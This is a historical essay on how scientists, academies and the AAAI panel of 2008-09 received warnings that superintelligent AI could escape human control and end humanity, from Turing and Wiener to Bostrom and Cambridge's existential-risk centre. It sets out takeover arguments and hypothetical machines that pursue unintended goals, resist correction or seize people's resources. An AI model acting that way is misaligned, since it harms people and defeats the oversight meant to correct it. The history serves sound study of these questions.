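# How scientific institutions received warnings that AI could end humanity

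## Where the warning came from and who heard it, 1951 to 2007

Some scientists and philosophers have warned that people could build machines more intelligent than themselves, lose control of them, and go extinct or forfeit their future as a result. Scientists gave this warning first, in the 1950s and 1960s. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) then mostly stopped discussing it, and by the 1990s it came mainly from a small movement called transhumanism, which favours using technology to overcome ageing, disease, limited intelligence and other human constraints. Academies (self-governing bodies of elected scientists that also advise governments) and professional societies (membership bodies for a discipline) published almost nothing about it before the late 2000s.

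### The terms and the argument

Much of the vocabulary comes from the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) used that phrase for any risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The definition excludes a terrible war from which civilisation recovers, but it includes what Bostrom calls "technological arrest", in which human life goes on and people never manage to turn themselves into something more than human. A reader without transhumanist hopes can accept that extinction would be a catastrophe without accepting that technological arrest would be one.

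In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all areas, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He left open whether it would run on a computer or on cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious. Companies and the scientific community do not count, since they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person can, such as holding a conversation. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid growth in machine intelligence that, according to a 1965 hypothesis, would follow once a machine could design machines better than itself.

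The core argument runs in three steps:

1. People build a machine that surpasses them in the abilities that give one party power over another, such as planning, science and engineering.
2. The machine pursues goals that are not theirs. This takes no malice, only a mistake. In Bostrom's example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.
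3. People cannot correct the machine, because it acts too fast, because they do not understand what it is doing, or because it is strong enough to stop them.

A critic can reject any of the three steps. Such machines may be impossible or centuries away, their goals may simply be the ones their programmers gave them, or someone may always be able to switch them off. The argument does not require an intelligence explosion, since the three steps could still lead to the same outcome without one, but more slowly and with more chances to intervene. An explosion would take the machine from rough equality with people to overwhelming superiority before anyone had time to learn from small accidents.

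An institution can respond to a warning like this in four ways. One of its members can speak personally, which commits the institution to nothing. It can host a debate, by lending a lecture hall or printing an article, and so grant that the subject deserves a hearing. It can publish an assessment, in which a panel weighs the evidence and the institution puts its name to the process. Or it can endorse a position as its own. People who want the warning taken seriously tend to describe hosting as if it were endorsement, and people who find the warning silly sometimes make the same mistake.

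### The first warnings came from inside science

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, raised the matter in a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester on which a panel discussed each guest's talk. Its regulars included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He credited the thought to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872, and did not say whether the outcome would be good or bad. The talk covers only the first of the argument's three steps.

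Norbert Wiener was a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. On 27 December 1959 he lectured to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), and the association's journal *Science* printed a version the following May. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) began by disputing the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put in, and that a machine must therefore always stay subject to its makers.

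Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing programs give fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces won and command of the board, then pick the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviews past games, finds the weights that would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones, and uses them in later play. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, such programs could beat the person who had written them. The programmer had chosen the factors but no longer knew why the machine made a given move.

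From this Wiener concluded that human correction of a machine, though possible in theory, could come too late to matter, even if the machine were not superintelligent. Control depends on feedback, so the operator must see what the machine is doing, understand it, and act before the damage is done. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he receives no signals about where his limbs are. Wiener's ordinary example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before realising that production should have stopped six months earlier. His grave example was a machine that learns to run a nuclear war from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while destroying the country. Anyone who sets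 such a process going, he wrote, had better be sure that the purpose in the machine is the real one and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener thought that the human brain would stay ahead of machines at some level of reasoning "for a long time at least". So his warning, unlike Bostrom's, applies even to fairly stupid machines, because the danger he described comes from speed, opacity and badly stated purposes.

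Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program that Wiener had used to make his point, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Its apparent intentions, he argued, are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer has set. Samuel was right that nothing magical happens inside the machine, and Wiener had invited the rebuke by writing of clever slaves who dominate their masters. But the bottle factory has no will either, and it causes harm by carrying out its owner's instruction to the letter. Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions is close to a problem Bostrom described forty years later, when he wrote that the makers of a superintelligence might mistakenly make a subgoal its final goal.

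Samuel did not soften his position. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in draft comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani on Wiener's work, wrote that the later Wiener had "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and judged the fears "largely unjustified" by events. The same comments show that Wiener had changed his mind. In 1952 Wiener had written that the danger of machines was only that of "our own stupidities and shortcomings".

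The third of these early texts, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), gave the intelligence explosion its name. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a *New Yorker* profile of Bostrom, quotes that passage together with Good's complaint that hardly anyone made the point outside science fiction.

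Good gives the proviso about docility half a sentence. He opens the paper by saying that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and much of the paper concerns a theory of how the brain stores memory and meaning. He was enthusiastic about building the machine, though he noticed a difficulty. He was also relaxed about whether his ideas were fully worked out. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who knew him, told Khatchadourian that Good called many of them "partly baked ideas".

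Scientific bodies gave the warning a hearing in these years. An AAAS committee listened to Wiener, and *Science* published his warning and, four months later, Samuel's rebuttal. According to a note that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, Good's paper grew out of talks in 1962 and 1963, the later one in the AI sessions of a general meeting of the IEEE, the engineers' professional society. Neither the AAAS nor the IEEE went on to assess or endorse the claim.

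The public heard a cruder version of the warning. A newspaper clipping in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* puts Wiener's views under the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener agreed that there was "definitely" a danger of computers getting the upper hand, but attributed it to human "intellectual laziness". In October 1964 the business magazine *Fortune* ran a feature on the subject, *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), which opened with the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster.

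### Why AI researchers dropped the question

The founders of AI had expected to come close to Good's machine quite soon. Their 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College included making machines "improve themselves" among its aims. Herbert Simon, who attended, predicted in 1957 that machines would reach human intelligence within a "visible future". Simon also saw the control problem. He later said that people would need to keep the computer's goals in line with their own, but added, "I am not convinced that this will be difficult."

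Then the research stalled. Early programs proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in one case with a proof more elegant than the book's, but programs that worked well in the laboratory were useless outside it, and picking up a ball turned out to need an overwhelming amount of computation. Funders lost patience, and the field entered the first of its "AI winters". Bostrom later wrote that the field's name became "an unwanted epithet" among academics and their funders. Researchers who wanted to keep working broke the problem into pieces such as vision and speech, where partial success was still useful. A program that recognises objects, for example, can guide a forklift. Khatchadourian writes that once researchers had set aside the goal of a whole mind, questions about what would happen if the field succeeded came to seem "distant, even silly".

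That was a sensible reaction. Promising too much had badly hurt the field, and speculation about godlike machines made equally large claims about what AI could do, only with a bad outcome. Researchers in 1985 also had nothing to study, because there was no system whose goals anyone could plausibly worry about. Wiener had been able to point to a checkers program that came to play better than its author.

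Transhumanists interpreted the same history differently. Bostrom argued that AI had stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s because it lacked computing power, borrowing figures from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In the mid-1960s, generous defence funding bought AI researchers $10 million machines. By the late 1980s they were using $10,000 workstations. Computers became cheaper about as fast as the budgets shrank, so the computing power available for AI stayed for decades at roughly the level of an insect's brain. If that was the cause, the failure of the early programmes was not evidence of what would happen once the hardware improved.

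### The mailing list, the essay and the institutes

Transhumanism took shape in the 1980s, and its liveliest meeting place in the 1990s was an online discussion group run by the Extropy Institute in California. The Extropians were libertarians who hoped to abolish disease and death, upload minds into computers and spread through the universe. They wanted superintelligence because they thought it would help them achieve these goals. Bostrom, then a graduate student in London, found the group in 1996. Other members included the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI.

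Bostrom soon helped to found a more academic rival, the World Transhumanist Association. Khatchadourian dates this to 1997. Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, dates it to 1998, the year about twenty scientists and writers issued the Transhumanist Declaration. The declaration, as quoted in The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning*, acknowledges "serious risks" from new technologies but still supports transforming the species.

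Bostrom wrote his paper on superintelligence in 1997 and published it the next year in a journal of futures studies. The *New Yorker* profile presents it as a text about something perilous but irresistible, and accurately quotes the end of its conclusion: if people can guarantee that superior machines will never harm them, they will build the machines, and if they can't, they will probably build them "nevertheless". But the paper mentions danger only there and in one other paragraph near the end, about whether people will choose to build superintelligence. The rest is a forecast. Bostrom estimated that the brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second, based on about 10¹¹ neurons with some 5,000 synapses each, firing about 100 times a second at perhaps five bits a signal. Moravec, scaling up from the retina, had estimated 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹².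 If speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and Bostrom's between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom also offered a "wild guess" that neuroscience would need about fifteen years to supply the principles for the software. His definition of superintelligence also went to the mailing list, in his *FAQ* (1998).

These ideas reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. Joy, who was not a transhumanist, feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the building of machines at the scale of molecules) and robotics could all produce things that copy themselves, so that a small group or a single accident might do damage that had once required a state. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that scientists should give up some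 lines of research altogether. Joy was a respected computer scientist, but he wrote for himself rather than on behalf of an institution.

Bostrom, who thanks Joy for discussions in the 2002 paper on existential risk, took nearly the opposite position on what to do. Bostrom argued that people would get around bans on commercially valuable technologies, so it was better to influence the order in which technologies arrive, speeding up the protective ones and slowing the dangerous ones. Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting", because people would have to face its dangers sooner or later and an early superintelligence could help with everything else.

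The profile dates the idea of existential risk to 2002, but Bostrom presented a first version of the paper in April 2001, at a Palo Alto gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. In his ranking of the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, nuclear war second, and third the possibility that the world is a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. "Badly programmed superintelligence" comes fourth and gets one paragraph. Bostrom offered the order only as a basis for discussion. He put the overall chance of an existential disaster at at least 25 per cent, which he called a "subjective opinion".

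Yudkowsky had his own organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, named after the transhumanists' term for the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and history changes course. Khatchadourian writes that it began operating out of Silicon Valley in 2005 and published on the dangers of AI. But *Effective Altruism* (Gleiberman 2023), a paper critical of the movement, quotes texts that the institute had already put out by 2002. These are appeals for donations to bring about superintelligence, presented as the most effective charity available, rather than warnings. Yudkowsky's early project was to build a "Friendly AI", and he came to dread AI only later.

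Also in 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*, a best-seller that predicted people would merge with machines. It must have been the only thing many scientists read on the subject, and its tone was triumphant. Kurzweil wrote that he took 250 supplement pills a day to stay alive until technology could reverse ageing, which he expected it to do in the 2010s.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford opened in the same year. The profile's date here matches Ough's account and the institute's closing statement of April 2024, which gave its lifespan as nineteen years. The money came from James Martin, a computing entrepreneur and futurist who had just given Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Bostrom's share paid for a few people for three years. Ough describes an early agenda that leaned towards the ethics of human enhancement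 but also included catastrophic risks, with AI not yet central. Oxford's philosophy faculty now hosted work on the subject, though that did not mean the faculty agreed with the warning, and no computer science department hosted such work.

### Two communities and the line between them

By the mid-2000s AI researchers were asking how to make a device work, while transhumanists were asking what would happen to the world if it worked completely. An answer to one question doesn't settle the other, and a person who is very good at one may have no special competence in the other.

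They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. AI researchers accepted a claim when it was backed by a working program or a proven theorem. Bostrom relied on subjective probabilities, arguing that nobody can learn about extinction by trial and error because nobody would survive the first error. If he was right, scientists were wrong to demand the usual data here. But many bad ideas also cannot be tested against data, and his argument does not help tell them apart from good ones. When the transhumanists did make a claim that others could check, the result was mixed. In October 2005, Bostrom added a note to his 1998 paper saying that an IBM supercomputer had passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power on schedule, but that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. This did not refute his forecast, because he had allowed for a delay of up to ten years before AI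 laboratories got machines that powerful. A sceptic could still fairly conclude that AI had lacked more than hardware.

Where the warning was published also affected who saw it. Wiener published in *Science* and Good in *Advances in Computers*, and AI researchers could hardly avoid seeing either. A generation later the warning circulated on a mailing list, on the websites of small institutes and in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. That journal was refereed, but Oxford's record of Bostrom's paper there names as its publisher an institute that transhumanists had founded. In the paper, Bostrom thanks the philosophers Peter Singer and John Leslie and the economist Robin Hanson, among others, but no leading AI researcher.

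The widest gap may have been in what each side hoped for. The people issuing the warning were mostly the same people who wanted superintelligence, immortality and the colonisation of space. They saw no contradiction, since a future that good would be terrible to lose. To an outsider, they seemed to be selling both paradise and protection against disaster.

Scientists in such a situation tend to do what the sociologist Thomas Gieryn in 1983 called "boundary work," marking off science from what they regard as non-science. Gieryn argued that they have no fixed test for this. In each quarrel they stress whichever features of science separate them from the rival at hand, and they do so to extend their authority, shut out competitors, and protect their autonomy and funding. One of his cases was the anatomists of nineteenth-century Edinburgh, who kept phrenologists out of the university. As the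 example suggests, boundary work can exclude people who deserve it, so the term describes how an exclusion happens without implying that the excluded are right or wrong.

AI researchers had stronger reasons than most to police this boundary, because the name of their field had been an embarrassment for two decades. "Traditionally, this topic domain has been occupied by cranks," Bostrom told Khatchadourian. He thought academics had stayed away largely because they did not want anyone to confuse them with "flaky, crackpot type of things". Bostrom and his allies also set up the World Transhumanist Association partly to distance transhumanism from the Extropians, whose politics had become a liability for anyone seeking a hearing in universities.

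When serious people avoid a topic because cranks have taken it up, they leave it to the cranks, which gives other serious people more reason to avoid it. The silence of qualified scientists is then no longer good evidence about whether the claim is true, since they would have been just as silent if it were. This is the strong version of the transhumanists' complaint. Bostrom's published version was that scholars had done more work on "the life-habits of the dung fly" than on existential risks. He blamed the novelty of the technologies, the speculative and interdisciplinary nature of the subject, and a dislike of thinking about something so depressing.

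But the comparison with the dung fly is unfair, because superintelligent machines did not yet exist to be studied. An AI researcher in 2005 who declined to study how to control them could give good reasons unrelated to reputation. Nobody knew how to build such a machine or what its design would look like, so nobody could say which precautions would apply. The available forecasts came from people who had repeatedly predicted dramatic advances within twenty years. Many more immediate problems also needed researchers' time. These reasons do not answer Wiener's argument, which did not depend on superintelligence and which the field had dropped. According to Khatchadourian, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the researchers' main professional society, had paid virtually no attention to the social and ethical consequences of its members' work when it elected Horvitz,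 Good's old acquaintance, as its president in 2007.

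## The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Horvitz commissioned the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It was the first formal review of the warning by a professional society. On its web page for the panel, AAAI asked the members to consider machines that might match or surpass human intelligence, and to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". The page mentions Good and his intelligence explosion, as well as Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction author who had written of an inevitable march towards a "singularity".

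Horvitz seems to have had two purposes for the panel. According to its charge, anxieties about AI among the public and scientists were a reason for the field to think more about the long term. The panel was also asked to separate the "myths" in those anxieties from the "potential realities", which suggests that Horvitz expected to find some myths. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, recalled asking the members to look for opportunities as well as "rough edges", and to consider whether acting early would help. By 2014 he held that scientists should address people's anxieties about losing control of AI even if they turned out to be unwarranted.

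### The members and the meeting

AAAI lists twenty-five panel members, including the two chairs, Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University. Nearly all were prominent AI researchers, including Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun, who had worked on the self-driving car Stanley. The chairs divided the panel into three subgroups. David McAllester led the one on the pace of progress, concerns and control; Milind Tambe led the one on disruptive advances; and David Waltz led the one on ethical and legal questions.

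The members talked by email and phone for several months, then met over the weekend of 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. AAAI's photograph of the attendees shows nineteen people. On 15 July the chairs and six other members gave a one-hour public briefing in Pasadena at IJCAI, the field's big international conference. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) advertised the briefing as highlights of the panel's deliberations. Eleven days later the *New York Times* ran a front-page story headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", though most of the scientists thought nearly the opposite.

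### The interim report

That August, the chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. It began with the panel's "deep enthusiasm and optimism" about what AI would do for healthcare, transport, education and science, and then covered each subgroup in turn.

McAllester's subgroup started with fears "expressed by lay people" and popular in science fiction for decades. The chairs described a utopian outlook, which they associated with Kurzweil, and a catastrophic one, which they associated with novels and films about robots. They thought both outlooks frighten people because both involve radical change and often a loss of control over the machines. The panel reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion and felt "overall skepticism" about such an explosion, a "coming singularity" and the large-scale loss of control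 of intelligent systems.

The subgroup therefore suggested telling people and organisations about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes", and turning their attention to shorter-term problems that somebody could act on. But panelists agreed that researchers needed better methods for understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems, to "minimize unexpected outcomes". Verifying a system means establishing in advance, by proof or systematic checking, that it will stay within certain bounds. Some members also wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" better, to distinguish its possible forms, and to find out how likely and dangerous each would be.

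The reassurance is compatible with the request for verification, since someone can think a fire unlikely and still want the wiring checked. The request for a definition fits less well. If the panel still needed a good definition of an intelligence explosion to understand its likelihood, it is hard to see how it could already tell the public that the likelihood was low. The wording looks like a compromise, since the chairs attributed the plan for reassurance to "the group" and the request for a definition to "some panelists".

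The other two subgroups dealt with more immediate matters. Tambe's subgroup wanted more research on using AI to protect privacy, and on machines that can explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties and hand control back to people smoothly. It also discussed malicious software that might one day study a person or an organisation for a long time and then secretly do serious damage. The chairs knew of no such case, but the panel wanted defensive research to begin before there was one. Waltz's subgroup asked who would be liable if an autonomous system caused unforeseen harm, for instance in choosing a medical treatment or targeting a weapon. It also considered how people would respond to machines that appear to care about them but have no feelings.

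Machines that explain themselves and hand back control would partly address Wiener's old worry that operators cannot follow a fast machine. The panel accepted this part of the warning, though the chairs did not connect it with Wiener anywhere in the interim report. The panel was sceptical of the part that came from Good.

### The comparison with 1975

In 1975 molecular biologists had met at Asilomar to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. Their meeting became a standard example of scientists taking responsibility for dangerous work. Horvitz and Selman admitted that they had picked the site mainly because it is "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting". They also liked the symbolism, and hoped to produce a report as crisp and digestible as the biologists'.

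The chairs wrote that their meeting's link to the biologists' meeting was only symbolic. The biologists had met during a moratorium on their research, when their field was moving fast and decisions were urgent. AI, the chairs wrote, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its own researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. The chairs still saw reasons for a study, because companies were putting AI to use faster than before, people relied more on automation, and toolkits would soon give sophisticated methods to developers outside the research community. Some panelists believed that the sense of urgency existed mainly among non-experts, who could already read Kurzweil's book and would soon be able to see a film of it.

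In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from 2015, Selman pointed out another difference. The biologists' experiments, he wrote, had posed immediate risks to researchers and the population, and the biologists could reduce those risks considerably with physical containment and a ban on certain experiments. He thought AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would find it much harder to restrict the underlying technologies, such as face recognition or the autonomous systems that self-driving cars need.

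These two differences have opposite implications. A field can wait if progress is slow, but one with no equivalent of a sealed laboratory should start looking for one early, since the search may take a long time. In 2009, the chairs mentioned only the first difference.

### The missing reasons

The interim report is seriously incomplete as an assessment. Horvitz and Selman recommended "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" but did not give that rationale. They cited no papers on the subject and gave no probability or period over which the likelihood was supposed to be low. They did not say which earlier writings the panel had read, or which step of the argument in them failed. AAAI's charge had named Good, a statistician, but Horvitz and Selman attributed the idea to futurists, science-fiction writers and the general public. The charge also covered the timing of AI's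 successes, and the official name of Tambe's subgroup included "nature and timing", but the report contains no forecast of when machines might reach human-level ability.

The closest the panel came to giving a reason was the chairs' remark about slow progress, which they made to explain why 2009 was unlike 1975. The remark deserves some weight, because robots of the time could barely see or hear, and many confident predictions from the previous half-century had failed. The panel could have argued that if thousands of clever people had worked on machine intelligence for decades with only modest results, intelligence may be hard to improve, and a machine trying to improve its own design would struggle too. But that argument would have shown mainly that nothing drastic was imminent, and the panel's subject was the long term. Good's hypothesis implies nothing unusual until machines are better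 than people at designing machines, so slow progress in 2009 was compatible with an intelligence explosion in 2060 or with none at all.

Selman's recollection helps explain the gap. He wrote in the same slides that members generally favoured careful study but saw "no high urgency for immediate action". The warnings came from outside AI, and members found them "too alarmist and perhaps 'over-hyped.'" This suggests that the panel judged the warnings partly by who gave them. The report likewise contrasts a "panel of experts" with "futurists and science-fiction authors", which is boundary work in Gieryn's sense. It was a mild case, since the members read some of the outsiders' writing and gave it a third of their effort.

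McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, did not share the panel's "overall" skepticism. After the *Times* story, McAllester, who headed an academic computer science institute in Chicago, talked about the singularity with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. In Fortnow's blog post *The Singularity* (2009), McAllester declines to name a date but thinks the singularity could come in the next couple of decades and "will definitely happen eventually". He expected two milestones: easy conversation between people and computers, then an "AI Chain Reaction", in which a computer builds a better version of itself and the process repeats.

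McAllester's chain reaction is the same idea as Good's hypothesis, and he was nearly certain of it. In Fortnow's account, McAllester does not predict a catastrophe, so he may have shared the panel's doubts about loss of control but not its doubts about an intelligence explosion. Fortnow thought the singularity would never come, because he believed people have a self-awareness and a kind of reasoning that computers can't have. One of the first commenters compared him to the nineteenth-century chemists who believed that nobody could synthesise organic compounds in a laboratory. Without the panel's reasons, we can't tell how many of its members agreed with Fortnow and how many simply thought the singularity was far off.

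Grosz later summarized the panel's findings more frankly. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, her slides for a 2015 conference session, she listed "differences of opinion within AI community" about loss of control and about utopian and dystopian futures. The interim report barely hints at these differences.

### Who was absent, and what became of the final report

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had just published a book on how to build machines that behave morally, remarked in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that "no members of the machine ethics community" had been at the event. The list of twenty-five attendees doesn't include Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Kurzweil or Vinge either. A professional society can reasonably ask its own experts first, and these experts were the right people to judge whether machines were likely to become very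 capable soon, but they had less expertise on what such machines would do to the world. The panel seems to have recognized this, at least on ethics and law, where it discussed the value of bringing in ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars.

The lack of argument would matter less if a fuller document had followed. The chairs clearly expected one in August 2009, when they described their text as background and a high-level summary and noted that the panel had not yet issued its final report. That sentence remained when Springer reprinted the text as a chapter of the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, as Horvitz and Selman (2012), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. AAAI's page for the panel still lists a report on myths and realities as forthcoming, but offers only the chairs' report, the slides from Pasadena and the *Times* article. A final report apparently never appeared,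 and Horvitz later set up a longer-running study at Stanford University.

AAAI came close to publishing an assessment of its own. Its president commissioned a review, a qualified panel spent months on it, and two chairs summarised the result under their own names. The association did not adopt the summary as its position, though critics could easily quote it as if it had.

### Replies from those who expected superintelligence

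Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, quoted the sentence about "low likelihood" a year later. Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, counted the panel among the calming voices, along with Kurzweil, whom the chairs had used as their example of a radical. Hibbard argued that neuroscience had shown the mind to have a physical basis, that technology can eventually do anything physically possible, and that machines much more intelligent than people would therefore probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. His premises don't support that timing, since they give no date. He partly agreed with the panel about control, allowing that people might not need to fear losing it, but he feared the people who would keep it. He foresaw mass unemployment, robot armies serving dictators, and a society in which the rich could buy larger minds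 and use them to get richer.

In a response printed with the 2012 chapter, the AI researcher Itamar Arel read the report as an expression of the field's "disappointment and frustration" at not having had its breakthrough. He thought people in that position naturally judge AI by the narrow systems they have, but that a breakthrough might still come in the "not so distant future". He named deep machine learning, which uses layered structures loosely modelled on the brain's cortex, as one example of promising work. Arel did not claim to know that catastrophe was likely, but he wanted researchers to assume that human-level machines were plausible and ask how long people would be able to control them. He warned that simply dismissing such scenarios could prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

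Vinge, whom the charge had named, was much gentler. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was valuable, and called it the most important measure for a good outcome. He wrote that the singularity differed from climate change because talk of it was only partly about avoiding disaster, and nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" for help.

Selman became president of AAAI himself. In a 2021 podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute, *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence*, he guessed that AI with general abilities was 20 to 25 years away, and agreed that superintelligence was inevitable if people did not go extinct first. He still thought the risk of such systems turning on people was "manageable".

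## University centres, physicists and Bostrom's book, 2010 to 2014

The AAAI panel had attributed the warning to futurists, science-fiction writers and the public. By the end of 2014, a former president of the Royal Society, a Nobel laureate in physics, a co-author of the standard AI textbook and Stephen Hawking had also given it, using largely the same argument.

### Martin Rees and the Cambridge centre

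Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century* in 2003. Sophie McBain's 2014 *New Statesman* article, reprinted by the Oxford Martin School, reports that he gave mankind a 50/50 chance of surviving to 2100. But in the book, Rees gave those odds for present civilisation, so they also cover disasters from which people could eventually recover.

Rees was president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010. His pessimistic book came out before then and evidently did not deter the fellows from choosing him. But the book did not commit the academy to its views, and AI was not Rees's main worry. Price (2013) wrote in *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* that biotechnology got the most attention in Rees's work. Rees sounded closer to the transhumanists on the far future. He liked to point out that any creatures alive when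 the sun runs out of fuel, six billion years from now, will be as different from people as people are from bacteria.

The concern with AI came from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped to build Skype. In the summer of 2011 he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge, and said he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from cancer or heart disease. He later said that he had been feeling particularly pessimistic that day. Price had heard of the intelligence explosion but had never met anyone in the software business who took it so seriously. He introduced Tallinn to Rees, and by June 2012 the three had formed a project that *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (Kurzweil Library, 2012) described as a response to dangers from AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change.

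That November the University of Cambridge publicised their plan for a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* (2012). The announcement began with Good's 1965 paper, which it wrongly placed in *New Scientist*. Price told the university that it was "an additional danger" if such risks stayed outside serious investigation for "sociological reasons", and that he wanted to give them "academic respectability". Bostrom and his allies had been making the same complaint for a decade, but Price was the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy and made it through his university's press office.

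Cambridge hosted the centre at little expense, with seed money from Tallinn. When McBain visited in 2014, the centre had Hawking, the ethicist Peter Singer and the entrepreneur Elon Musk as advisers, but was still looking for funds to hire a couple of postdoctoral researchers. Bostrom's institute at Oxford had grown to eighteen full-time researchers and also depended on philanthropy. One of them, Daniel Dewey, had left a software job at Google because he could not solve the AI safety problem of how to tell a machine to achieve a simple goal without otherwise having a dramatic effect on the world.

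Price argued in the *New York Times* in January 2013 that human intelligence is the product of accidents and constraints, such as the width of the birth canal and a supply of about 1,000 calories a day. He said that it has stayed roughly constant for thousands of years and is the reason people dominate other species. He thought technology was likely to escape those constraints, and that the most important constant in human affairs would then start to change.

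Price asked readers who thought machines would never get that far whether a machine could do what a fish does, or an early mammal. Wherever they drew the line, they had to name the next thing biology does that no machine could do. He also argued that a machine incapable of philosophy might still be better than people at controlling the environment. A furniture factory, for example, might be better at it if it worked out how to seize the resources people live on.

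This is a good reply to someone like Fortnow, who thought computers could never have human self-awareness, but a weak one to a sceptic who expects such machines in three hundred years. Price admitted that he had no great expertise in AI and had not seen a strong case for Tallinn's level of pessimism. He argued instead that there was no compelling reason for confidence, and compared precautions to wearing a seat belt. The comparison supports funding a few research posts, which cost little, but not halting AI research, which would mean giving up a great deal.

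On Less Wrong, the web forum that Yudkowsky had founded, *NYT Article about Existential Risk from AI* said Price's essay contained nothing new to regular readers, but welcomed the mainstream attention to the subject. A Cambridge zoologist told Price that AI risk seemed far-fetched compared with designer bacteria, while admitting he was no expert. BioEdge's *Universal bereavement, an inspiring achievement* likened the project to the pessimism of the satirical songwriter Tom Lehrer "without the humour".

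### The article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

Physicists became involved through Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Tegmark (2017) writes in *Life 3.0* that he resolved at New Year 2014 to stop complaining about things unless he was prepared to do something about them. That spring he founded the Future of Life Institute with his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Harvard graduate student Viktoriya Krakovna, and Tallinn, who promised up to $100,000 a year. On 15 March about thirty people met at the Tegmarks' house and broadly agreed that the first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. Frank Wilczek, an MIT physicist and Nobel laureate, suggested starting with a newspaper article. Tegmark recruited Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom he had not yet met.

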